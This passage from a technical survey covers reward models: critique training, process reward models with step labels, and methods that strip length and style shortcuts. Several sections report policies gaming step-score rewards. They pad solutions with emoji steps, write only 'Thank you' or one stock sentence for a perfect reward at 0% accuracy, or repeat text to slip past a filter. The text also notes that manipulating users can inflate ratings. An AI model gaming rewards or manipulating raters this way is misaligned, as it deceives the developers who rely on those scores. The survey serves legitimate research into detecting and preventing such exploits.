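| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| Outcome only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 67.4 | 72.6 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 12,000 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 66.6 | 71.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

The rationale-consistency method of Wang and colleagues did no better than outcome-only training, but it used only 12,000 pairs, compared with 60,000 for outcome-only training. The method needs human reasons, which the other 48,000 pairs lacked. Good reasons may have made up for the missing pairs, or the extra pairs may have contributed little. An outcome-only run on the same 12,000 pairs would distinguish these explanations.

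RM-NLHF was trained on all 60,000 pairs but did only about as well as outcome-only training, so unequal data can't explain the weak results of both earlier methods. The small size of the models might explain them, since the original experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, most of which had already been trained to reason at length. Teams may also tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. The comparison did not include R-Align.

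EnGRICH beat outcome-only training by about three points on average with both base models. On RM-Bench, the benchmark here that most directly separates style from substance, the gains were smaller, at 1.3 and 2.1 points. EnGRICH may therefore have improved judgment in general more than it reduced reliance on style, but confirming this would require results on the separate splits.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time with Gemma3-12B.

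| Version | Average over seven benchmarks | Right verdicts with flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3 | 17.1% |
| No revisions after eight wrong judgments | 69.3 | 19.9% |
| No reward for critiques | 68.2 | 25.8% |
| Critique supervision only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1% |
| No further training for the helper that lists points | 66.7 | 23.0% |

The fourth version makes up for the unequal data in the main comparison. It used all 60,000 preference labels and supervised critiques on the 12,000 pairs that had human critiques, but its average was the same as with outcome-only training. The RM-NLHF team found a similar mixture harmful, so rewarding reasons on part of the data did not raise accuracy in either case.

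The last version also failed to beat outcome-only training, so EnGRICH's advantage in accuracy depends on continuing to train the helper, which learns from preference labels alone on four fifths of the pairs. But when the team kept all 60,000 labels and increased human critiques from zero to 12,000, both the benchmark results and the quality of the generated critiques improved.

Finally, Li and colleagues trained policies against the Gemma3-12B reward models and tested them on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions. The original policy scored 84.8%. Outcome-only training and both earlier methods lowered this slightly, to between 83.6% and 84.1%, while EnGRICH raised it to 87.1%. The gap between EnGRICH and outcome-only training is small, at 18 of 541 prompts, but unlike the gains on Arena-Hard, it can't come from a judge that shares the reward model's preferences.

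## Labelling the steps of a solution

Step labels mark the reasoning inside an answer, whereas the critiques in the previous section explain a judge's verdict on it. A process reward model learns from these labels to score each step of a solution, and the developer combines the step scores into a single score. Step labels therefore affect that score directly, while labels for a separate attribute head may not. In mathematics, step labels help a reward model detect solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. But much of this problem returns when the labels are estimated from final answers, and policies quickly learn to exploit the step scores.

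### Right answers from wrong steps

Consider this solution to the jacket question:

1. 25% of €80 is €20, which leaves €60.
2. 10% of €60 is €6.
3. €20 and €6 make €26, so the discounts come to 26%.
4. €80 less €26 is €54.

The answer is right, but step 3 confuses euros with per cent, since €26 is 32.5% of €80. Taking 26% off a €200 jacket would give €148 instead of €135. Training on final answers gives this solution the same label as a sound one. The final answer is then a kind of shortcut, because a correct answer usually, but not always, indicates good reasoning.

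The final answer is a less reliable sign of correct steps on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first error in solutions by twelve open-weight language models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K (school maths), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

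The last two figures depend partly on how the experts defined an error, because they also counted missing justifications, and olympiad problems require more justification. The experts also often disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five annotators gave the same result. Step labels are hardest to collect on the problems where final answers are least informative. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, the first three annotators all agreed only 47.8% of the time.

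### From step labels to one score

A process reward model reads the problem and the solution up to step *t*, then predicts the probability *p*ₜ that the step is correct. If the label *y*ₜ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the usual loss is

−Σₜ [*y*ₜ ln *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*ₜ) ln(1 − *p*ₜ)].

Annotators often stop at the first error, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake. The first three steps of the jacket solution are then labelled 1, 1 and 0, and step 4 has no label. If the model predicts 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the loss is 0.21. If it misses the error and gives step 3 a probability of 0.90, the loss is 2.41. Training on the final answer would instead reward the model for approving the whole solution.

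The table shows four ways to combine the step scores, assuming the model scores step 4 at 0.90 and every step of the two sound solutions at 0.95.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Sum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, step 3 wrong | 0.08 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 0.90 |
| Two steps, both right | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps, all right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 9.50 | 0.95 |

The sum ranks the flawed solution above the sound two-step one because the flawed one has more steps. The product favours short solutions, since every step multiplies the score by a number below one. The choice of rule can therefore introduce a length bias that was not in the labels. Length affects the minimum only because each extra step is another chance of a low score.

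The product and the minimum of the step scores work about equally well for picking the best of many solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) got 78.2% of problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. They used the product and acknowledged that it is slightly biased against longer solutions.

### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of final-answer and step supervision, and found that the results differed mostly in the reasoning. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another imitated solutions written by people. Each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected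 one. Annotators then checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system for reasoning errors.

| How the solver learned | How a solution was selected | Wrong final answer | Reasoning error despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
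| From human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

One solution from the first system multiplied a daily total by two because "there are 2 days in a day", and so got the right total for two days.

The first two rows compare ways of training the solver, and the last two compare reward models. The step labels made little difference in the reward model comparison. The 0.9-point gap in reasoning errors corresponds to about two of the 200 solutions, which is fewer than the annotators disagreed about.

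The reward model trained on final answers seems to have learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a wrong step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, because in maths a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. ProcessBench later found a 3.5% error rate on GSM8K, which supports this point about maths. The model trained on step labels also had only 1,560 labelled solutions to learn from.

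Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and many more labels. They trained one version of GPT-4, the process reward model, on the step labels in PRM800K, and another on the final answers of about ten times as many solutions. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems when selecting from 1,860 solutions to each, a KL divergence of about 6.5. Its lead over the outcome-trained model grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-trained model got slightly worse with more solutions to choose from, which suggests that it was selecting solutions that exploited its flaws.

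The process reward model also did best on 234 questions from newer exams in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition maths. With 100 solutions per question, it chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two large models had learned from different solutions, because the annotators mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier process reward model had rated highly. So the team ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large process reward model instead of annotators to label one set of solutions. They trained one small model on the step labels, a second only on whether the large model had labelled every step correct, and a third on whether the final answer was correct. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, and final-answer labels worked worst.

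This experiment separates two benefits. The second model did better than the third because its labels did not reward solutions that reached the right answer by luck. The first did better than the second because its labels also showed where the error was, whereas a single label for a ten-step solution leaves ten places where the mistake could be.

In a further experiment, labelling convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random, which makes the high price of labelling each solution easier to justify.

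But these tests graded the selected solutions only by their final answers. They show that step labels help a reward model select solutions with correct answers, but they did not measure how often the reasoning was sound. Lightman and colleagues also did not train a policy to maximize the reward model's scores.

### Estimating step labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) derived labels from rollouts instead. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the share of completions that reach the known answer determines the step's label. Developers can use that share directly (a soft label) or count the step as correct if any completion succeeds (a hard label). Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

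Rollouts estimate whether a solution will reach the right answer from a given step, not whether the step itself is correct. In the jacket solution, most completions after step 3 would subtract €26 from €80 and reach €54, so the wrong step would be labelled correct. The reward model would again learn to give the flawed solution a high score.

Labelling errors can be common for both correct and wrong steps. If the completing model solves a hard problem only 10% of the time after a correct step, all eight completions will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the correct step will count as wrong. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one of eight completions will succeed 83% of the time, and the wrong step will count as correct.

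In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared 7-billion-parameter models trained on step labels from different sources. The table gives each model's F1 on ProcessBench, which combines accuracy at locating the first error with accuracy at recognising error-free solutions. It also gives the share of final answers that were correct when each model chose the best of eight solutions.

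| Source of the step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts from *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| The team's own rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even though their dataset was the smallest. But a developer who looked only at the last column would have chosen the team's own rollouts. None of the four models beat a simple majority vote, which got 66.2%. Rollouts had an advantage on GSM8K, where the model that completes the solutions rarely fails.

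The clearest evidence that rollouts restore the shortcut comes from the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. In the pooled published results, the model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in about 4% of these solutions, compared with about 33% for the model trained on human labels.

Rollout-trained models can also behave like outcome reward models. For four published process reward models, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked best for rollout-trained models, while the product or minimum of the step scores suited models trained on judgments of each step. This is because rollout-trained models estimate the chance of success, so a sound solution to a hard problem might start at 0.20 and end at 0.95. The minimum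 would be 0.20 although no step was wrong.

To improve the labels, the team kept only solutions for which the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but training on the rest worked as well as training on the judge's labels for the full set. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger filtered set scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and located the error in about 56% of the right-answer cases, well above the model trained on human labels.

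Newer methods learn to score steps without human step labels, but they have not made those labels unnecessary. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a solution as only as good as its worst step and uses final answers to infer which step is worst. Its method did better than other methods that use only final answers, but worse than training on human step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low ProcessBench score for a model trained on pseudo-labels.

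### How policies exploit step scores

A policy trained against step scores can raise its reward without solving the problem, and the rule for combining the scores influences how.

#### Padding

If the reward sums the scores of a solution's steps, the policy can raise its reward by adding steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on MATH with a reward for correct final answers plus the score of every step. The policy's solutions grew much longer, and it ended up less accurate than a policy rewarded only for correct answers.

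One of its solutions opened with the steps "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 even though the solution did neither. It then gave steps that were a single word or an emoji. One of these, "nothing", scored just 0.13 but still increased the total score, which reached 146.

Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, clipping, replaces each score *p* with min(*p* − η, 0), where η is a threshold. With η at 0.9, the four steps of the jacket solution get 0, 0, −0.8 and 0, and a hundred good steps would total 0. The second rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. Adding up these differences cancels the scores in between, so more steps can't keep raising the total. Both remedies stabilised training in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

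#### Credit from the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. In their method, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's reward, and later steps get nothing. Suppose the jacket solution's steps have rewards of 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.8:

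| Step | Reward | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Summing the step scores lets a good step after an error cancel the error's penalty, and it gives the opening steps the most credit. When Cheng and colleagues trained a policy this way, it learned to write introductory thoughts about a problem and never solve it. Taking the minimum score penalises correct steps that come before an error, as training on final answers also does, but those steps can regain credit from other solutions in which they lead to a sound ending.

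With a 7-billion-parameter policy, training on the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy over five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum instead raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for rewarding correct final answers, and matched the final-answer method's accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the training steps.

That 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the policy. At about step 270, the policy began to exploit the minimum as well, by writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A harmless remark contains no error, so its lowest score is high, and any attempt at the problem could only lower it. The minimum can therefore encourage the policy to write almost nothing, whereas the sum encourages it to write too much. The reward model's design contributes to this because it processes text from left to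 right and scores each step without information about whether more text follows.

#### Robust to style until a policy trains on it

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found the same collapse when they trained a policy with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model, again using the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy had a perfect reward and 0% accuracy. It answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

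This reward model had looked robust on fixed solutions. Rephrasing a solution, or making it wordier or more concise, lowered its score by an average of 0.01. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted lowered the score by 0.85. A second process reward model, Skywork-7B, was almost as insensitive to style but less sensitive to content. Changing the numbers lowered its score by 0.45, and adding a false assumption to the solution lowered it by only 0.15.

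The team then trained a policy against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see how much of the gain came from wording, they rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing cut it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

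These results illustrate the difference between audit data and policy-induced data, although the two Skywork tests used models of different sizes. Style hardly affected the scores of ordinary solutions, but training produced unusual solutions whose scores depended heavily on style. The other 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning either, given the policy's accuracy. The problems, from the AIME competition, were probably too hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, so the experiment can't show how a more capable one would have behaved.

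Tests of process reward models usually measure how well the models locate errors or rank solutions. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that neither measure shows what happens when someone constructs solutions to maximise the model's score.

#### Adding some final-answer checks

Using a small number of known answers can prevent the empty solutions. Cheng and colleagues rewarded correct final answers on about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and used step scores throughout. Training remained stable, and the average benchmark score rose to 53.3%, five points higher than with rewards for final answers alone. Most of that lead came from one benchmark of only 40 problems, but the combination also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with two other base models.

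This protection failed in another run, where the team doubled the weight of the step scores. The policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted them, and the process reward model did not penalise repetition because its training data contained no examples of it. Training collapsed within five updates. A filter that withheld the reward from repetitive solutions did not help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the filter missed.

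*VeriGate* (2026) also warns against using process reward models as the main reward. They seem safer when used to choose among solutions from a policy that hasn't trained on their scores, or to supplement a reliable check of the result.

### Answers without checkable steps

Few open-ended answers have steps like those of a maths solution. In a letter of advice, a false sentence doesn't invalidate the next paragraph, so annotators can't stop at the first error. Using the lowest step score would also let one poor sentence decide the whole letter's score. Annotators would need a way to check each claim, because otherwise they are likely to trust confident sentences, as Hosking and colleagues found for whole answers.

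Some parts of an open-ended answer can still be checked. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores the individual statements in a doctor's note. In one example, the reward model gave a very low score to a treatment that the language model had invented. The same note left out a planned MRI scan. This omission did not make any statement wrong, so the method caught it with a separate completeness score. Step labels only describe what an answer contains, so a developer who uses them for open-ended text still needs labels for the whole answer.

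*VersaPRM* (2025) requires a good step to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate to its context and a sensible way to proceed. It gives correct but redundant steps a separate label, "OK", which could help discourage padding. But it also labels a step bad if checking it takes a lot of effort, so a model trained on such labels may favour easily checked claims over equally true ones that are harder to check. For answers based on retrieved documents, *PRO-Step* (2026) judges both the logic of a step and whether the documents support it.

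The problem is harder when the steps are an agent's actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so developers estimate it from the eventual outcome. These labels have the same weakness as rollouts in maths, because an unnecessary or harmful action can still precede a success. The paper's alternative is a program that checks the formally defined properties of a step.

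Policies exploit step scores in these tasks too. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, with a language model scoring each turn. Late in training, the agent kept gathering evidence and often never produced a final edit, so the step reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. In three types of task, this agent did about as well as one trained only on outcomes (0.568 against 0.559). In a fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, while the outcome-only agent improved by 0.050. Step scores may therefore be useful early in training, even if their labels are too unreliable for the policy to optimise against for long.

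Outcome labels are also likely to be less reliable outside maths. For example, Uesato and colleagues point out that manipulating a user may improve the user's rating. Training on such ratings gives a reward model no signal that the manipulation was wrong. A step label could mark the manipulation as wrong if the annotator recognises it.

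## Targeting the shortcut itself

Quality labels give a reward model more evidence about what makes an answer good, but they don't stop it from also using length or formatting as shortcuts. Alternative methods target the shortcut directly, either by discouraging its use during training or by removing it from the trained model.

In the earlier example where annotators valued substance *s* and length *l* equally, a reward model with enough capacity to represent both learned the score *s* + *l* despite a clean label for substance. Subtracting *l* leaves *s*, which corrects a bias that came from the annotators. But this only works if the model has learned substance. If its score is just *l*, subtracting *l* leaves zero for every response, and the model performs at chance.

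### A separate head for length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts two heads on a shared representation, one for quality and one for length. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the sum of their scores, so the two heads fit the preferences jointly. After training the reward model, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score.

Two further losses keep the heads apart. The first is

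|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length),

where ρ is the correlation across a training batch. If the quality score correlates with length at 0.3 and the length score at 0.8, this loss is −0.5. Its minimum, −1, requires a quality score that is unrelated to length and a length score that tracks it perfectly. The second loss is the absolute dot product of the two heads' weights, which is zero when the heads read perpendicular directions in the representation.

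The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 human preference pairs. Annotators had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, preferred answer longer | Accuracy, preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the second loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
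| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, but the last two columns changed much less. Judging by those columns, ODIN still chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. ODIN's loss calculates the correlation separately for the preferred and rejected answers in a batch, so it hardly ever compares two answers to the same prompt. It can therefore miss a length bias within prompts, which may explain the smaller change. The length calibration that Lamparth and colleagues tested also missed this kind of bias.

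ODIN still produced better policies. Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal average length so that a judge's bias toward long answers could not decide the result. Above about 210 tokens, the best ODIN policies beat the best policies trained on the ordinary reward model, even though the team had given those policies length penalties and more tuning. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred ODIN's.

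Later results suggest that correcting for length alone is not enough. In the SMORM team's tests outside the training distribution, the gold score declined when a policy trained against ODIN with PPO. Reward models can also be biased against verbose answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer and two correct ones, one concise and one verbose. An older model favoured verbose answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to reduce that preference, more often chose the wrong answer when the correct one was verbose.

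### Penalising a list of shortcuts

Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, extends the idea to several shortcuts at once. The developer measures each shortcut in every answer, using a program to calculate length and lexical diversity (the share of words that are not repeats) and GPT-4o to rate traits such as sycophancy and tone from 0 to 10.

With *a* and *b* as the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, the loss is

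−ln σ(*a* − *b* − λ₁*K*) + λ₂ Σⱼ ρⱼ²,

where ρⱼ is the correlation between the reward score and shortcut *j* across a batch. Squaring it penalises a preference for short answers as much as one for long answers. *K* measures how similar the two answers are in their shortcuts, from almost 0 for very different answers to 1 for identical measurements. Subtracting λ₁*K* makes the model work for a larger gap on pairs whose shortcuts match, where the preference must rest on something else. The effect is small at the strengths the team used. With λ₁ at 0.1, its highest value, and a score gap of 0.8, the push on a fully matched pair rises only from 0.31 to 0.33.

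On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary model's correlated strongly with length. Yet PRISM scored 90.6% on the easy split and 46.9% on the hard one. ODIN's flaw may explain this gap, since PRISM also measures correlation across prompts. Another possible cause is Markdown, which RM-Bench varies but the list of shortcuts did not include.

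The list included GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity. Penalising a correlation with helpfulness discourages the model from rewarding something most developers want. Any method that works from a list depends on the developer correctly telling shortcuts apart from real qualities. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on knowing the shortcuts in advance.

### Varying quality instead

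There may be too many shortcuts to list, but a given question usually has only a few qualities that matter, so Srivastava and colleagues built CROME around those qualities. A language model lists them, for example accuracy or relevance, and then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The original and the rewrite form a new preference pair. For the jacket question, the model might take the correct €54 answer and change only the second discount so that the rewrite reaches €52, and the label would favour the original.

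Such an edit can change other features too. A clearer answer may also be longer, in which case the pair rewards length along with clarity. CROME therefore adds neutral pairs, which need no further rewriting. It takes two existing answers, places them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the question becomes "Why do leaves turn red in autumn?", both jacket answers are useless, and neither deserves a higher score for being longer or better formatted. With *d* as the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

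−½[ln σ(*d*) + ln σ(−*d*)],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when *d* is 0. A gap of 2 raises it to 1.13.

A reward model trained on the ties could learn to ignore length when both answers are off topic but still reward it when they are relevant. Experimental results mostly suggest that training avoids this problem.

The table shows CROME's accuracy on RewardBench when each model gives a single score. RRM is an earlier method that supplements the training data with answers to other prompts. All the models learned from the UltraFeedback preferences, and CROME also learned from the rewritten pairs.

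| Base model | Average: ordinary | RRM | CROME | Chat Hard: ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 46.3 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 38.3 | 49.3 | 53.6 |

CROME had the best average with every base model, but much of its lead over RRM came from Safety. On Chat Hard, the category closest to a test of shortcuts, RRM scored higher with the two larger models. With a version of Gemma-2-9B that reads both answers together, CROME beat RRM by 5.3 points on average and also scored higher on Chat Hard.

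That version did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. CROME was not trained on any of these changes. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead was already present on RewardBench.

CROME also kept its advantage under mild optimisation. With 4 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's selection in 28% of cases and the ordinary model's in 14%. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. On GSM8K, which is scored against known answers instead of by a judge, CROME stayed ahead at every number of answers tested.

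CROME's new pairs are a form of quality label, but they train the reward score directly through the preference loss, whereas attribute ratings train a separate head.

### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which is meant to separate quality from shortcuts without a list of either. CausalRM splits the last hidden state into two smaller sets of numbers, one meant for quality and the other for everything else. The reward head uses only the first set. Training penalizes the information in that set to discourage the model from storing details there that don't help predict preferences. A further loss trains the model to reconstruct the original hidden state from the two sets together.

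An extra head then tries to predict preferences from the second set, and training adjusts the network to make that prediction fail. This technique, called gradient reversal, is meant to remove anything relevant to the reward from the second set. But shortcuts also predict preferences. If annotators prefer longer responses, the extra head could use length to predict their preferences, so training removes length from the second set. The reconstruction loss then encourages the network to store length in the first set, where the reward head can use it. The losses can filter out features that are unrelated to the labels, but none of them separates quality from a shortcut that predicts the labels well.

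CausalRM did better in experiments than this analysis suggests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with normal training, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. The losses should have encouraged CausalRM to use such a predictive phrase. Perhaps the random noise that CausalRM adds to both sets, or the limit on information, made a small fixed phrase harder to exploit. The result may not extend to length, which the network can detect from many features at once.

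CausalRM also helped in policy training on maths, where answers can be checked against known ones. PPO with the ordinary reward model lowered accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of problems with awkward numbers, from 54.5% to 50.3%, while PPO with CausalRM raised it to 71.0%. GoalRM, which doesn't split the representation and learns by contrasting preferred and rejected answers, reached 70.1%, so the split may account for little of the gain.

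### Giving shortcut-dependent pairs less weight

*DynaCF* keeps the ordinary architecture and changes how much each training pair counts. Liu and colleagues use fixed rules to edit the preferred answer's surface, for example by removing Markdown, filler or overconfident phrases. Validity checks discard edits that change too many words, and edits to maths or code must keep every number. During training, the current reward model scores the edited answers, and the pair's sensitivity is

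*S* = average margin shift + μ × flip rate,

where μ sets the extra penalty for flips. The pair's Bradley–Terry loss then gets the weight

max(0.1, 1 − *S*).

A pair whose margin shifts by 0.3 without a flip gets a weight of 0.7. The earlier jacket pair, whose margin fell from 1.2 to −0.3, would get the minimum weight of 0.1. The method does not rescale the shift, so pairs reach the minimum more often when a model's scores are more spread out.

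One rule lowers a pair's weight only when the preferred answer is much longer than the rejected one. Pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer therefore can't lose weight for length. In effect, the method gives more influence to these counterexamples, which mattered so much in Tu and colleagues' experiments. But the data must contain some. If every preferred answer were longer, as in the first jacket example, lowering all the weights would leave the model with the same ambiguous evidence.

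Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same HelpSteer3 preferences in each of these runs and tested it on RM-Bench.

| When the sensitivity scores were calculated | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| Once, after the first steps | 90.0% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| Throughout training | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

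When the scores were updated as the model changed, accuracy rose by 8.7 points on the hard split and barely changed on the easy split. This is strong evidence that the model relied less on style, because the base model and preference pairs were the same. An 8-billion-parameter model improved less, from 49.8% to 54.4% on the hard split.

Scores from before training did harm because the model had not yet learned which features to reward. Its reactions to the edits were poor predictors of the shortcuts it would later use, so the weights suppressed useful pairs more or less arbitrarily. Adding the edited answers as extra preference pairs lowered the overall RM-Bench score from 73.1% to 72.6%, or to 71.8% with a larger weight on the new pairs.

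DynaCF needs no extra human labels and uses about 12% more computation. But its rules still amount to a list of shortcuts, and Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against the resulting reward model.

### Editing a finished reward model

If a shortcut corresponds to a direction *v* in the last hidden state, a developer can remove it without any training. For a head with weights *w*, and *v* scaled to length 1, the edit is

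*w*_new = *w* − α(*w*ᵀ*v*)*v*.

When α is 1, moving an answer's hidden state along *v* no longer changes its score. Fein and colleagues instead remove the direction from the hidden state before it reaches the head, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. With a linear head, the two operations give the same scores.

The right direction is hard to find. Suppose the score is *s* + 0.6 × *l*, where *s* is substance and *l* is length. Removing the pure length direction leaves *s*. But if the long answers used to find the direction were also more substantial, the developer might get a direction made of 0.6 parts substance and 0.8 parts length. Removing that direction leaves 0.35 × *s* − 0.26 × *l*, so the score now penalises length and has lost about two thirds of its weight on substance.

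Fein and colleagues reduce this risk by using pairs that differ mainly in the shortcut. For length, they had a language model expand correct maths solutions, then averaged the difference between the hidden states of the long and short versions. The edit narrowed the accuracy gap between verbose and concise correct answers in both the older model that favoured verbosity and the newer ones that penalised it.

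They also tested length edits when selecting the best of 64 answers. On GSM8K, the average strength of the correlation between score and length within prompts fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

A similar edit reduced the models' bias against answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure", but this approach failed for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models preferred the response that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the agreement direction could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to prefer responses that agreed with users who were right.

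#### Learning directions from flawed answers

In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues used the flawed answers in RewardHackBench to find directions to remove from a reward model's head. For each of the three or four professional categories in which the model did worst, they took the pairs where it had preferred the flawed answer and averaged the differences between the hidden states of the flawed and good answers. They then removed all the resulting directions at once.

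Across eight reward models, accuracy on the targeted categories rose by an average of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning on the same examples, mixed with general preference data, raised accuracy much less. The average gain on RM-Bench's hard split is 2.4 points in the paper's text but 5.3 in its table. One model's 20.7-point rise accounts for almost half of the table's average. The team also considered RM-Bench when choosing α, so it is not an independent test.

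Setting α to 1 removes the direction. All eight models used a higher value, which makes the head penalise the feature it used to reward. At α = 1.25, the penalty is a quarter as strong as the original reward, and at 2.5, the highest value used, it is one and a half times as strong. This can compensate for an imperfect estimate of the direction, but it could also create the opposite bias. Average accuracy on categories outside the target fell for three of the eight models, by up to 1.9 points. Accuracy on pairs where polished writing hides a flaw fell for four models, two of which lost almost five points.

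### Compared with quality labels

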